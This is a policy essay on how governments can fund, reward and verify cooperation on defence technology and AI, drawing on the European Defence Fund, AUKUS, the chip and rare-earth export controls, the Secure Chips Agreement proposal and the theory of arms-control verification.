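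The rule seems to produce partnerships that are too large. Brehon (2025), in *European support to the defence industry*, found an average of 17 entities per project. At the funding level of the latest round, each would receive about €1 million. Taylor (2026), in *EDF 2.0*, reports criticism of a "sprinkler" approach that spreads small grants widely instead of concentrating on a few important capabilities. He attributes the approach to a political choice, since governments wanted geographical balance and some of their money back. The geographical spread has improved, with the share of funding going to Spain, France and Greece falling from 63% in the first year to 40%.

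By June 2025, four years after the fund began, no project had finished. Researchers told Taylor that sharing project information across borders can require as much paperwork as exporting finished weapons, and secrecy makes results almost impossible to publish. Partners may therefore struggle to exchange data even after they have formally agreed to work together.

The European Court of Auditors' *The Preparatory Action on defence research* (2023) found that most projects in the European Commission's €90 million pilot were still running when the much larger European Defence Fund opened, which reduced what the Commission could learn from them. It recommended a long-term strategy for getting the technology into use.

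It is also unclear whether European countries now cooperate more overall. In 2021 they spent only about 18% of their defence equipment money and 7% of their defence research money jointly, against benchmarks of 35% and 20% that ministers had set in 2007. The European Court of Auditors notes that the EU's defence agency has not consistently reported on joint purchases since 2022, because member states' data are incomplete. The court's 2026 review relied mostly on public information and was not a full audit.

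Many projects may never reach soldiers. Development projects need money from other sources and a letter of intent from a defence ministry, but the letter does not oblige the ministry to buy anything. If a failed project is worth nothing, an ally in the example should join a subsidised bid only if it sees at least a 46% chance that the system will enter service (27.5 divided by 60). Without the subsidy, the chance should be at least 83%. A grant that covers the whole cost removes this threshold. EDF research grants can cover up to 100% of eligible costs, so companies may form a consortium only to get the grant.

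A funder can reduce this risk by paying part of the subsidy late. It could hold back 15 of the 45 in the example until the armed forces of two countries have tested the system in an exercise. Small companies can't easily wait for their money, so the delay should apply to the large partners.

The EU has started to attach conditions to purchases too. Its SAFE programme offers up to €150 billion in cheap loans for defence equipment and generally requires countries to buy together. Until the end of May 2026, though, a country could also use the loans for contracts it signed alone. During that period SAFE was closer to the open subsidy. This was a reasonable way to speed up purchases during a war, but it did less for cooperation.

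### NATO's accelerator and AUKUS Pillar II

NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) supports companies without requiring them to bring a partner. For its 2026 programme it chose 150 companies from 24 countries, in areas that include autonomous vehicles and software to help commanders use data. Each starts with a grant of €100,000 and can use test centres across the alliance. The initial grants total €15 million, less than the average award to a European Defence Fund project in the latest round.

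DIANA's test centres probably do more for cooperation than its grants. If a Danish company tests its product at an Italian site and other allies accept the result, the company doesn't have to repeat the test for every customer. But DIANA cannot make any ally accept a result or buy a product. An auditor should judge the programme by counting companies' sales to governments other than their own.

AUKUS Pillar II has no common fund like the European Defence Fund. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States each pay for their own share of the work and combine the results. In England in April 2023, they flew a mixed group of drones that detected and tracked military targets together. The three countries exchanged AI models and retrained them during flight. This is closer cooperation than most European consortia have shown in public, and it needed no joint company or new institution.

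The three governments have no common budget, so each can quietly spend less when its own budget is tight, and no single auditor can follow the money across all three countries. They held a joint competition on electronic warfare in 2024, but each ran its own contest for its own companies, so no company had to find a foreign partner. Export exemptions among the three make joint work easier but do not fund it. A small shared fund for joint trials, with each country's percentage fixed, would make it easier to see who has stopped contributing.

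### The cost of dividing work by nationality

Governments that pay into a joint project usually want their own companies to get a matching share of the work. European officials call this *juste retour*, or fair return. This arrangement helps win support in each parliament, but it gives work to companies based on their location.

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed to divide work on the Eurofighter Typhoon in proportion to the number of aircraft each would buy, a rule meant to match work to military need. Different countries make the left and right wings, and each of the four has its own final assembly line. In the mid-1990s Germany cut its planned order from 250 aircraft to 140, which would have reduced its share of the work to about 24%. It was unwilling to give up so much work, and the partners settled the dispute when Germany agreed to buy 40 more aircraft, so the rule changed the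 size of its order.

Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2011 that the cost of each British Eurofighter Typhoon had risen by 75%. The way the partner countries divided the work was only part of the reason. Britain had also cut its order from 232 aircraft to 160, which spread fixed costs over fewer aircraft, and the early cost estimates had been too optimistic.

An old rule of thumb in defence economics is that the development cost of a joint project rises with the square root of the number of partners. By that rule, a project that costs one ally 100 would cost two allies 141, or about 71 each. If the project is worth only 60 to each of them, they would need a subsidy of about 15% of the total cost to break even. Four such allies would pay 200 in total, or 50 each, and would not need a subsidy. The rule is crude, but it shows how a subsidy for cooperation can end up covering the extra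 costs that cooperation creates.

Dividing work by nationality is likely to work especially badly for AI when it splits a single model among several national companies. Test data, independent evaluation and adaptation to local equipment are easier to share out. A funder can also balance the work over many projects and several years, as the European procurement organisation OCCAR aims to do, and let the best team lead each project. A country that gets little work on one model should still get full rights to use and inspect it.

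### What two causal studies show

Two good studies measure what defence research money does. Neither set out to measure cooperation.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of US Air Force grant competition for small businesses. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specifies what it wants, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need.

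Howell and colleagues compared companies that scored just above and just below the cutoff for an award. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because better companies win more often. Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and a company can hardly arrange to land just above the cutoff, so companies close to it should be similar except for the grant. The main sample has 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant before.

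| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the grant programme | +11.4 percentage points |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 points |
| Patent | +8.9 points |

Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They made a company more likely to win further grants from the same programme, which suggests that some companies were coming to depend on grants. The open competitions attracted younger companies, but this does not explain the whole difference. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to the conventional programme, and conventional topics produced more patents when their wording was less specific.

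This is a reason for funders of joint work to set strict rules about who must take part but let the partners decide what to build. A call for proposals could, for example, require partners from two countries and a common test. This suggestion is an inference, because the companies in the study applied individually and nobody measured whether they later worked together. Patents and venture capital also don't measure how safe a system is.

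Anduril, the best-known winner in the study, shows how open funding can increase competition. It won its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. It went on to beat Boeing and Lockheed Martin for a place in a drone aircraft programme. But Anduril also leads the team of companies building the Army's command network, so a company that enters the market as a rival can later become a partner.

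Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, used data on industries in OECD countries and on French companies to test whether government research money replaces private spending or adds to it. Governments may give more money to industries that are already growing, so Moretti and colleagues looked at changes in defence research spending that they could predict from national totals. A country's defence budget usually rises because of threats and politics, not because its aircraft industry, say, is about to invest more.

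"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to roughly 5% more private research in the same industry, and that private research in that industry also rose in other countries. This spillover can help allies, but it also gives each of them a reason to wait for the others to spend, as Olson and Zeckhauser would expect. The increase abroad does not show that countries cooperated. Foreign companies may have learned from the research, or they may have spent more to avoid falling behind, which is closer to racing than to cooperation.

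### Paying a former enemy

The best precedent for funding cooperation between rivals is the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Congress kept the programme going for decades.

The Pentagon mostly paid for equipment and for contractors to cut up missiles and bombers, and gave no cash to governments. American officials had the right to check how recipients used the aid. Over two decades the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up all the warheads on their territory. Some of this would have happened without the aid because treaties already required it, but Russia was short of money and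 would probably have taken much longer.

In a related programme, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a science centre in Moscow to keep unpaid weapons scientists from selling their skills to other states. It opened in 1994, and a sister centre in Kyiv followed. The Moscow centre gave grants for civilian research and paid the scientists directly, so that their institutes could not keep the money. It eventually spent more than $800 million on about 2,700 projects involving over 70,000 people, or around $11,000 a person.

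The evidence that this prevented proliferation is encouraging but limited. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a 2005 article. A fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. But scientists who won grants may already have differed from the rest. There was also waste. In 2007 American auditors found that more than half of the scientists paid by a similar programme at the US Department of Energy had no experience with weapons of mass destruction.

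Russia ended most of this cooperation as it grew richer and relations worsened. It did not want to renew the threat reduction agreement that expired in 2013, partly because it disliked the access and legal protection the agreement gave Americans. It stopped most of the remaining work on nuclear security at the end of 2014, after annexing Crimea, and left the Moscow science centre in 2015. The centre moved to Kazakhstan. Russia's withdrawal did not restore the weapons the programme had already destroyed, which is a great advantage of funding irreversible work.

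Joint work on AI testing could not copy the payments, because China can afford its own researchers and the United States would have little reason to fund them. Suppose a shared method for testing a missile-warning system is worth 8 to each country and costs each 5 to develop. If each pays for its own team, each gains 3. If one pays for both teams, it loses 2, even before it considers its rival's gain.

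Testing also produces knowledge that can improve a weapon, and nobody can count or dismantle that knowledge as they can a missile. The work should therefore start with problems where each side benefits from the other's competence, such as preventing false alarms or checking that a human operator can stop a system. The partners could use synthetic data and publish the methods, without exchanging models or operational records.

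An AI centre could copy the form of the science centres more easily than their purpose. A small institution in a third country, with staff from both sides and many modest projects, gives engineers a reason to keep meeting when diplomats are not speaking. It should receive several years of funding in advance. Even so, Russia's departure shows that such a centre depends on both governments still wanting it. If one of them withdrew, an AI centre would leave behind fewer irreversible results than the science centres did.

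### When the state owns part of a supplier

A government can also fund a company by buying a stake in it. The Pentagon did this in 2025 with MP Materials, a rare-earth producer, and in January 2026 it agreed to invest $1 billion in L3Harris's rocket-motor business. Neither is an AI developer, but a government could invest in one the same way.

A stake gives the state a share of the profits and a longer interest in the company than a single contract does. It may help a supplier build a factory or a data centre that private investors consider too risky. As a part-owner, the state also loses money if the product fails badly, which could make it more careful about testing.

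The problem is that the state becomes both the customer and a part-owner of one of the bidders. Suppose the winner of a contract worth 200 makes a profit of 30, and the state owns 15% of one bidder. A ministry that counts its share of the profit, 4.5, will choose that company even if a rival's offer is up to 4.5 better. This bias is small, but officials who approved the investment may also fear being embarrassed if it fails. Other companies will have less reason to bid, or to share their technology with a competitor that the buyer partly owns.

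Ownership also affects use restrictions. A developer with the Pentagon as a large shareholder would probably find it harder to refuse a contract term. It might keep its safeguards, but outsiders would have less reason to believe the developer had set them independently.

A Senate defence panel wants limits on the Pentagon's direct stakes in private companies, an oversight board and regular briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). The defence act that would contain these measures is still being negotiated. An oversight board would help most if it separated the officials who manage the shares from those who award contracts, and published the government's rights in each company.

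Europe has mostly kept the state further from individual companies. An EU facility that Taylor describes puts €450 million into private funds, which choose the companies. A third of the money comes from the EDF and the rest from the European Investment Fund. The NATO Innovation Fund, with €1 billion from 24 allies, has its own investment managers. Both arrangements give ministries less control over who gets the money, but they make it easier for a company from one country to take investment from several others. A direct American stake in a European supplier could make this harder, because a supplier that came under US government control would need special guarantees before it could receive EDF money.

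## Using export controls to reward cooperation

An export control lets a government withhold something that other countries already need, whereas a subsidy rewards cooperation with something new. Governments use export controls in two ways. Under denial, the supplier tries to keep a rival behind and refuses to sell to it whatever it does. Under conditional access, the supplier sells only to countries that accept agreed safeguards.

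In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a state gains at most 2 by racing. If it receives chips worth 3 only while it holds back, restraint becomes its better choice whatever its rival does. Denial withholds the chips whatever the state does. If this lowers its payoff by 3 in every outcome, the payoffs become 2, 0, −2 and −3, and the state still does better by racing. Denial can slow the race by leaving the state fewer chips, but it gives the state no reason to stop racing.

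Denying a rival chips can also weaken a later offer of access. A rival that has gone without foreign chips for several years will have invested in making its own, so the offer is worth less to it. It may also suspect that the supplier will cut off the chips even after it adopts the safeguards.

### The US chip controls since October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, has switched between the two approaches.

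| Date | What BIS did | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Denial |
| November 2023 | Adjusted the technical limits and required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world | Denial |
| December 2024 | Tightened the limits on China's ability to make advanced chips for military use | Denial |
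| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Conditional access for many countries, denial for China |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Access without the new conditions |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case | Conditional access |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Mostly denial |

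The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a general bargain. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, its stated aim was to give destinations access to the most advanced models and large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures. BIS dropped it within four months, after protests from industry and allies. A government that had begun to tighten its data-centre security to qualify would then have seen its neighbours get the same chips without doing so.

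BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licences for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The exporter must show that the use is not military, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and BIS requires a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places. These conditions concern who uses the chips and for what, but none requires a Chinese developer to test its models or the Chinese military to limit its own programmes in return for access.

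BIS issued the latest rule on 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. US prosecutors were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, explains the main provisions:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them.
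- Linked data centres count as one.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally repealed.

The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two leaders were friendly but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips. China's foreign ministry had already called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote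 access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

### China's controls on rare earths

China has similar control over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in missiles.

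In October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls and extended the controls to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, writes that even a trace of Chinese material could bring a product under the rules, and that this gave Beijing more leverage before a meeting between Trump and Xi. The United States had long applied its chip controls to foreign-made goods in the same way. After trade talks China suspended the October measures for a year, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The April licences remain in force.

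In June 2026 China also restricted exports to ten individual American organisations, two weeks after the United States expanded its list of Chinese military companies. Eight work mainly in defence, and another is MP Materials, the rare-earth producer that the Pentagon partly owns. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the move as largely symbolic for magnet exports, though it could raise costs and cause delays for American projects.

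The US and China can each hurt the other, which gives both a reason to keep their truce, and it has lasted for about a year. But it has a fixed end date, which weakens cooperation in a repeated game, and each side doubts that the other is keeping its commitments. US officials said in September that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The truce expires 38 days before the deadline for data-centre licences, so Beijing may have to decide whether to renew it before knowing how strictly BIS will apply the new rule.

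Both countries are also trying to end their dependence on each other. The Pentagon's stake in MP Materials and China's support for its own chipmakers serve much the same purpose. As these efforts succeed, each side has less to lose by ending the truce.

### Whether the controls work

Any estimate of how much computing power the controls have denied Chinese companies depends on a guess about how many chips they would have bought otherwise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that the controls had mostly achieved their aim. He reported that most assessments found diversion to be small, and thought that China was years if not decades from making such chips itself.

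The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, states that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies. The earlier view that little was getting through now looks wrong. Not all of this was smuggling, because a Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Malaysia without moving the chip. Morrison Foerster also considers the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge.

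Chinese companies' efforts to get around the controls are the best evidence that the controls hurt. Some rented computing power in other countries, which they would have had little reason to do if they had enough at home. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. A model's test scores are also a poor guide to how many copies of it a country can run. An army that wants AI agents in every headquarters needs chips to run them every day after training has finished, so a shortage could limit military use even if Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. The controls cannot have created China's wish for self-reliance, which was already a national priority in the five-year plan that began in 2016.

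The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a market they could not have won by themselves. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that his company had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out. By the time Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips and Huawei had taken the lead (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Huang had an interest in blaming the controls, but Beijing's behaviour supports him. In August 2026, Beijing let in only a limited number of H200s, under its own import licences. ByteDance and Tencent had US permission to buy up to 100,000 each but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November, after sales of $2.4 billion, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping approved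 chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

Market share is a poor measure of output, though, because a company can lead a market from which its main competitor is barred. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. ByteDance and Tencent alone later had permission to buy as many from Nvidia. Kessler was defending the controls, and his estimate is well over a year old, so Huawei's output may now be much higher.

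### The turn to open models

The controls may also have changed how Chinese developers work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted "forks", copies that developers make of a project to work on themselves. They compared large language model projects with other projects, and activity at Chinese hours with activity at American hours.

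After the events, the average language-model project gained 0.143 extra forks (copies) a week in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. The gap was widest around the events that directly restricted access to advanced chips. Relative to American researchers, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models or running them on small devices.

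Jin and colleagues present these results as associations, and there are good reasons for caution. They assigned each fork to a country by the hour it was made, counting those made up to about 17:00 as Chinese. GitHub records time in UTC, so this group would include forks from most of the European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and a popular new Chinese model alone could have raised activity. The Chinese government had promoted open and collaborative innovation since 2015, long before the chip controls.

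If the association is causal, it creates a problem for both uses of export controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot take them back. Any military can then download and adapt the model, so a supplier that controls chips has little control over who uses it. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers adopted Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Training the next model and running it for thousands of users still take many chips, so open models weaken but do not end a supplier's hold over computing power.

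The two views of the controls are compatible because they mostly concern different periods. Denying chips to a rival probably reduces its computing power for some years but speeds up the development of its own chip industry over a longer period. A government that expects the decisive advances in AI very soon may accept that tradeoff, although a rival that is behind and still hopes to win may respond by cutting safeguards. The tradeoff is bad for a government that wants the rival's cooperation, because it uses up leverage the government will need later.

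### A bargain with an expiry date

Suppose access to foreign chips is worth 10 to a country in the first year, and this value falls by 2 each year as its own chips improve. The safeguards it must accept in return, such as inspections and limits on military use, impose a burden of 5 each year. The last two columns show what happens if earlier denial of chips has led the country to invest more in its own industry, so that the value of access falls by 3 each year instead.

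| Year | Value of access, falling by 2 | Gain after safeguards | Value of access, falling by 3 | Gain after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 1 | −4 |

The bargain holds for three years in the slower case and two in the faster one. Reducing the cost of the safeguards from 5 to 3 extends the slower case to four years. The supplier can also offer newer chips, since permission to buy the H200, which dates from 2024, loses value quickly. If each new generation adds 2 to the value of access, the bargain can continue indefinitely, but the supplier would then be selling the rival something close to the best chips available, which supporters of denial want to prevent.

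These figures assume that both sides keep their word. A buyer that receives a year's chips in advance can drop the safeguards as soon as they arrive. It then gets 10 and nothing afterwards, which is still more than the 9 it would get from three years of compliance. The supplier can prevent this by shipping in small batches and checking the safeguards before each one. It could also sell access to computing power instead of chips, since it can switch off that access at once.

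Both solutions make the buyer more vulnerable to a supplier that breaks its promise. Suppose the buyer pays for a year's safeguards first, and the supplier might then withhold the chips. The bargain is worthwhile for the buyer in the first year only if the chance of that is below 50%. The limit falls to 37.5% in the second year and about 17% in the third, so the buyer has to trust the supplier more each year.

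American policy since 2025 gives a buyer little reason to trust that access will last. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule within months. In May 2026, it had to remind exporters that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had applied all along, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains. Senators have proposed giving Congress a say over individual licences for China, so another body could withdraw access. China's record as a supplier is similar. It has rationed one group of rare earths throughout the truce and keeps the right to restrict the rest.

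A supplier could make its promise more credible by agreeing to refund the cost of the safeguards if it stops deliveries without a proven breach. In the example, a refund of 5 would ensure that the buyer never loses by complying. The agreement should also list the breaches that justify a cut-off, so that a change of president or an unrelated trade dispute would not justify one.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

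Belfield proposes turning the chip controls into a standing bargain modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency applies its safeguards there. In Belfield's version, an International AI Agency would set safeguards for the most advanced AI and check that governments enforce them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that passed these checks. A country that failed could regain access by correcting the problem.

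He would build the system in four phases:

1. Give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Require a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing, and audit holders at random.
3. Build security features into the chips, such as hardware that can confirm a chip's location.
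4. Withhold the chips from countries outside the agreement.

Belfield gives two main reasons why this could work. First, many steps in the production of AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods in nuclear trade have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, so a few allied countries could run the system. Second, advanced chips, unlike uranium, go out of date within a few years or even months, so a buyer cannot stockpile them and then ignore the rules. But the same rapid progress works against the supplier if the buyer's own chips are catching up, as in the three-year bargain.

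He acknowledges that the scheme would encourage smuggling and home-grown chips, that excluded countries might resent a division into haves and have-nots, and that China might see it as hostile. On the last point, he argued that the 2024 controls cut China off entirely, whereas his agreement would show it how to regain access. The H200 licences have since given China limited access without such an agreement, which makes the offer less attractive.

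The nuclear precedent also shows how suppliers can undermine their own conditions. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at American urging, allowed civilian nuclear sales to India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exporters had strategic reasons, but countries that had given up nuclear weapons to qualify for the same trade could fairly ask what they had gained.

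Since Belfield wrote in 2024, the United States has dropped some of the rules he wanted to build on. An executive order required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States would now have to adopt safeguards at home before it could reasonably demand them abroad. The agreement would also miss much military AI, because it covers only the largest models and the best chips. For example, a drone that recognises vehicles can use a small model on a cheap processor.

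### Controls among allies

Conditional access has worked better between allies. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have been able to exchange most defence goods and technical data without an American arms-export licence. Congress allowed this AUKUS exemption only if the two allies' export controls were found comparable to American ones. Australia changed its law to qualify, and its researchers now need a permit to share controlled technology with many foreign colleagues, even inside Australia.

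The exemption rewards a safeguard that the United States wanted, and all three AUKUS countries benefit from keeping it. It could save weeks of waiting when engineers from one country need to adapt another's model during a joint trial. Technologies on an excluded list still need licences, and allies outside AUKUS get none of the benefit, so the arrangement can make wider cooperation harder. For example, if a Japanese company joins an AUKUS project, the partners may need licences again.

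The longest-running example of joint denial is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies used from 1950 to 1994 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom was based on an informal understanding, and each government enforced the shared lists of restricted goods itself. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter rules for trade with China because it wanted the business, and most other members followed. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state company sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that, according to American officials, helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Congress punished both companies after the Soviet Union already had the machines.

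CoCom also used conditional access in its last years. After the fall of communism, it offered Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia easier access to Western technology if they kept it from being diverted to others. Hungary set up its own export controls, and in 1992 the committee took it off the list of restricted countries. This precedent is encouraging, but Hungary already wanted to join the West and was not being asked to hold back in a contest with it.

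The current dispute among allies is over exports of chipmaking machines. The United States restricted exports of its own in October 2022. Japan did not follow with comparable rules until July 2023, and the Netherlands, home of the leading lithography company ASML, until that September. American companies complained that foreign competitors could take their Chinese customers in the meantime. Bills in the Senate would compel both countries to match American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

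Suppose two allies each sell a rival machines worth 10 a year. Denying the rival these machines is worth 14 to each ally, but only if both stop selling. If one stops alone, the other takes over its customers and earns 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each ally would rather keep selling while the other stops. Even when the other stops, an ally needs an extra reward of more than 6 to do the same, and a licence exemption like the one in AUKUS could supply part of it. If the machines are so specialised that neither ally can replace the other's, selling alone brings only 10, and each ally will stop if it trusts the other to stop. This is a reason to limit joint controls to the few machines with no substitute.

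A penalty of more than 6 would have the same effect in theory. But the United States can often restrict exports of a foreign machine only because it contains American parts or technology, so threats give Dutch and Japanese companies a reason to stop using them.

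## Making an agreement between rivals checkable and enforceable

A government that sells a rival chips in return for safeguards, or limits its own forces because the rival has promised to do the same, needs a way to check whether the rival keeps its word. Any such agreement must ensure that no party gains by cheating and that inspections do not harm a party more than the agreement benefits it.

Suppose cheating brings a gain of 20 and getting caught brings a loss of 100. If the chance of getting caught is q, the expected gain from cheating is 20 − 100q, which is negative when q is above 20%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 8 to each side before accounting for the effect of inspections, from which a rival may learn where a country's forces are weak.

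| Inspections | Chance of catching a cheat | Harm from exposed secrets | Value of the agreement | Expected gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief visits | 10% | 3 | 5 | 10 | Cheating pays |
| Targeted visits | 25% | 6 | 2 | −5 | The agreement can work |
| Access to everything | 60% | 10 | −2 | −40 | Nobody signs |

Targeted visits narrowly pass both tests. If they exposed secrets worth 9 instead of 6, none of these inspections would work. Negotiators can then try limiting something else. If cheating on that limit gains only 8, for example, brief visits are enough because the expected penalty is 10.

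### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement, and the other side can use this information in a war. Arming is expensive, so both sides should prefer to negotiate the same balance of power at a lower cost. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, which would be cheap compared with an arms race.

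In their model, one state might arm, and its rival offers it concessions for not doing so. In each period:

1. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors.
2. It decides whether to spend k on a secret weapons programme, which succeeds with probability λ.
3. If the programme succeeds, the rival sees the new weapon at once. If it fails, the rival still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher with inspectors.
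4. If the rival finds out, it withdraws the concessions and may arm or attack.

Leaving out the discounting of later periods, the state keeps the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

S is the most the deal can offer the state beyond what it would get without a deal, and G is how much better off the state is with the new weapon than if it gets caught. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. With S = 20, G = 60, k = 1 and a 10% chance of success, the rival has to detect at least 17% of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20%, it has to detect at least 44%.

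Inspections can also reveal too much, in which case the rival may prefer to drop the deal and use the information. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no deal is possible, even if both sides would be much better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. One followed the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons.

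Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in full view, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were.

In the 1980s, the United States demanded that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles allow inspections anywhere and at any time. It then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The 1987 treaty instead gave each side lasting access to one of the other's missile plants. American engineers devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

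The interwar case is the best evidence for the theory, because the same governments, in the same years, agreed on the weapons they could count from outside and failed to agree on the rest. The missile treaty is harder to interpret because Soviet leaders became less worried about inspections at about the time they began to want better relations with the West, and either change could have produced the treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it.

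### Why software is a hard case

A software update can change what a drone does without changing how it looks, so an inspector who examines the software once cannot know what the military will load later. Ongoing access to the code would help, but anyone who can study a targeting system's code can also learn how to fool it.

Coe and Vaynman's formula also assumes that a successful weapon becomes visible at once, as a new battleship would, but a software capability can stay secret after it works. If discovery depends entirely on monitoring, the required detection rates in the example rise from 17% to 25% and from 44% to 55%.

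*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapon technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use them.

| | Narrow use | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (long-range missiles) | Spying or restricted inspections can work (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Intrusive inspections can work (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" for agreements (cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons) |

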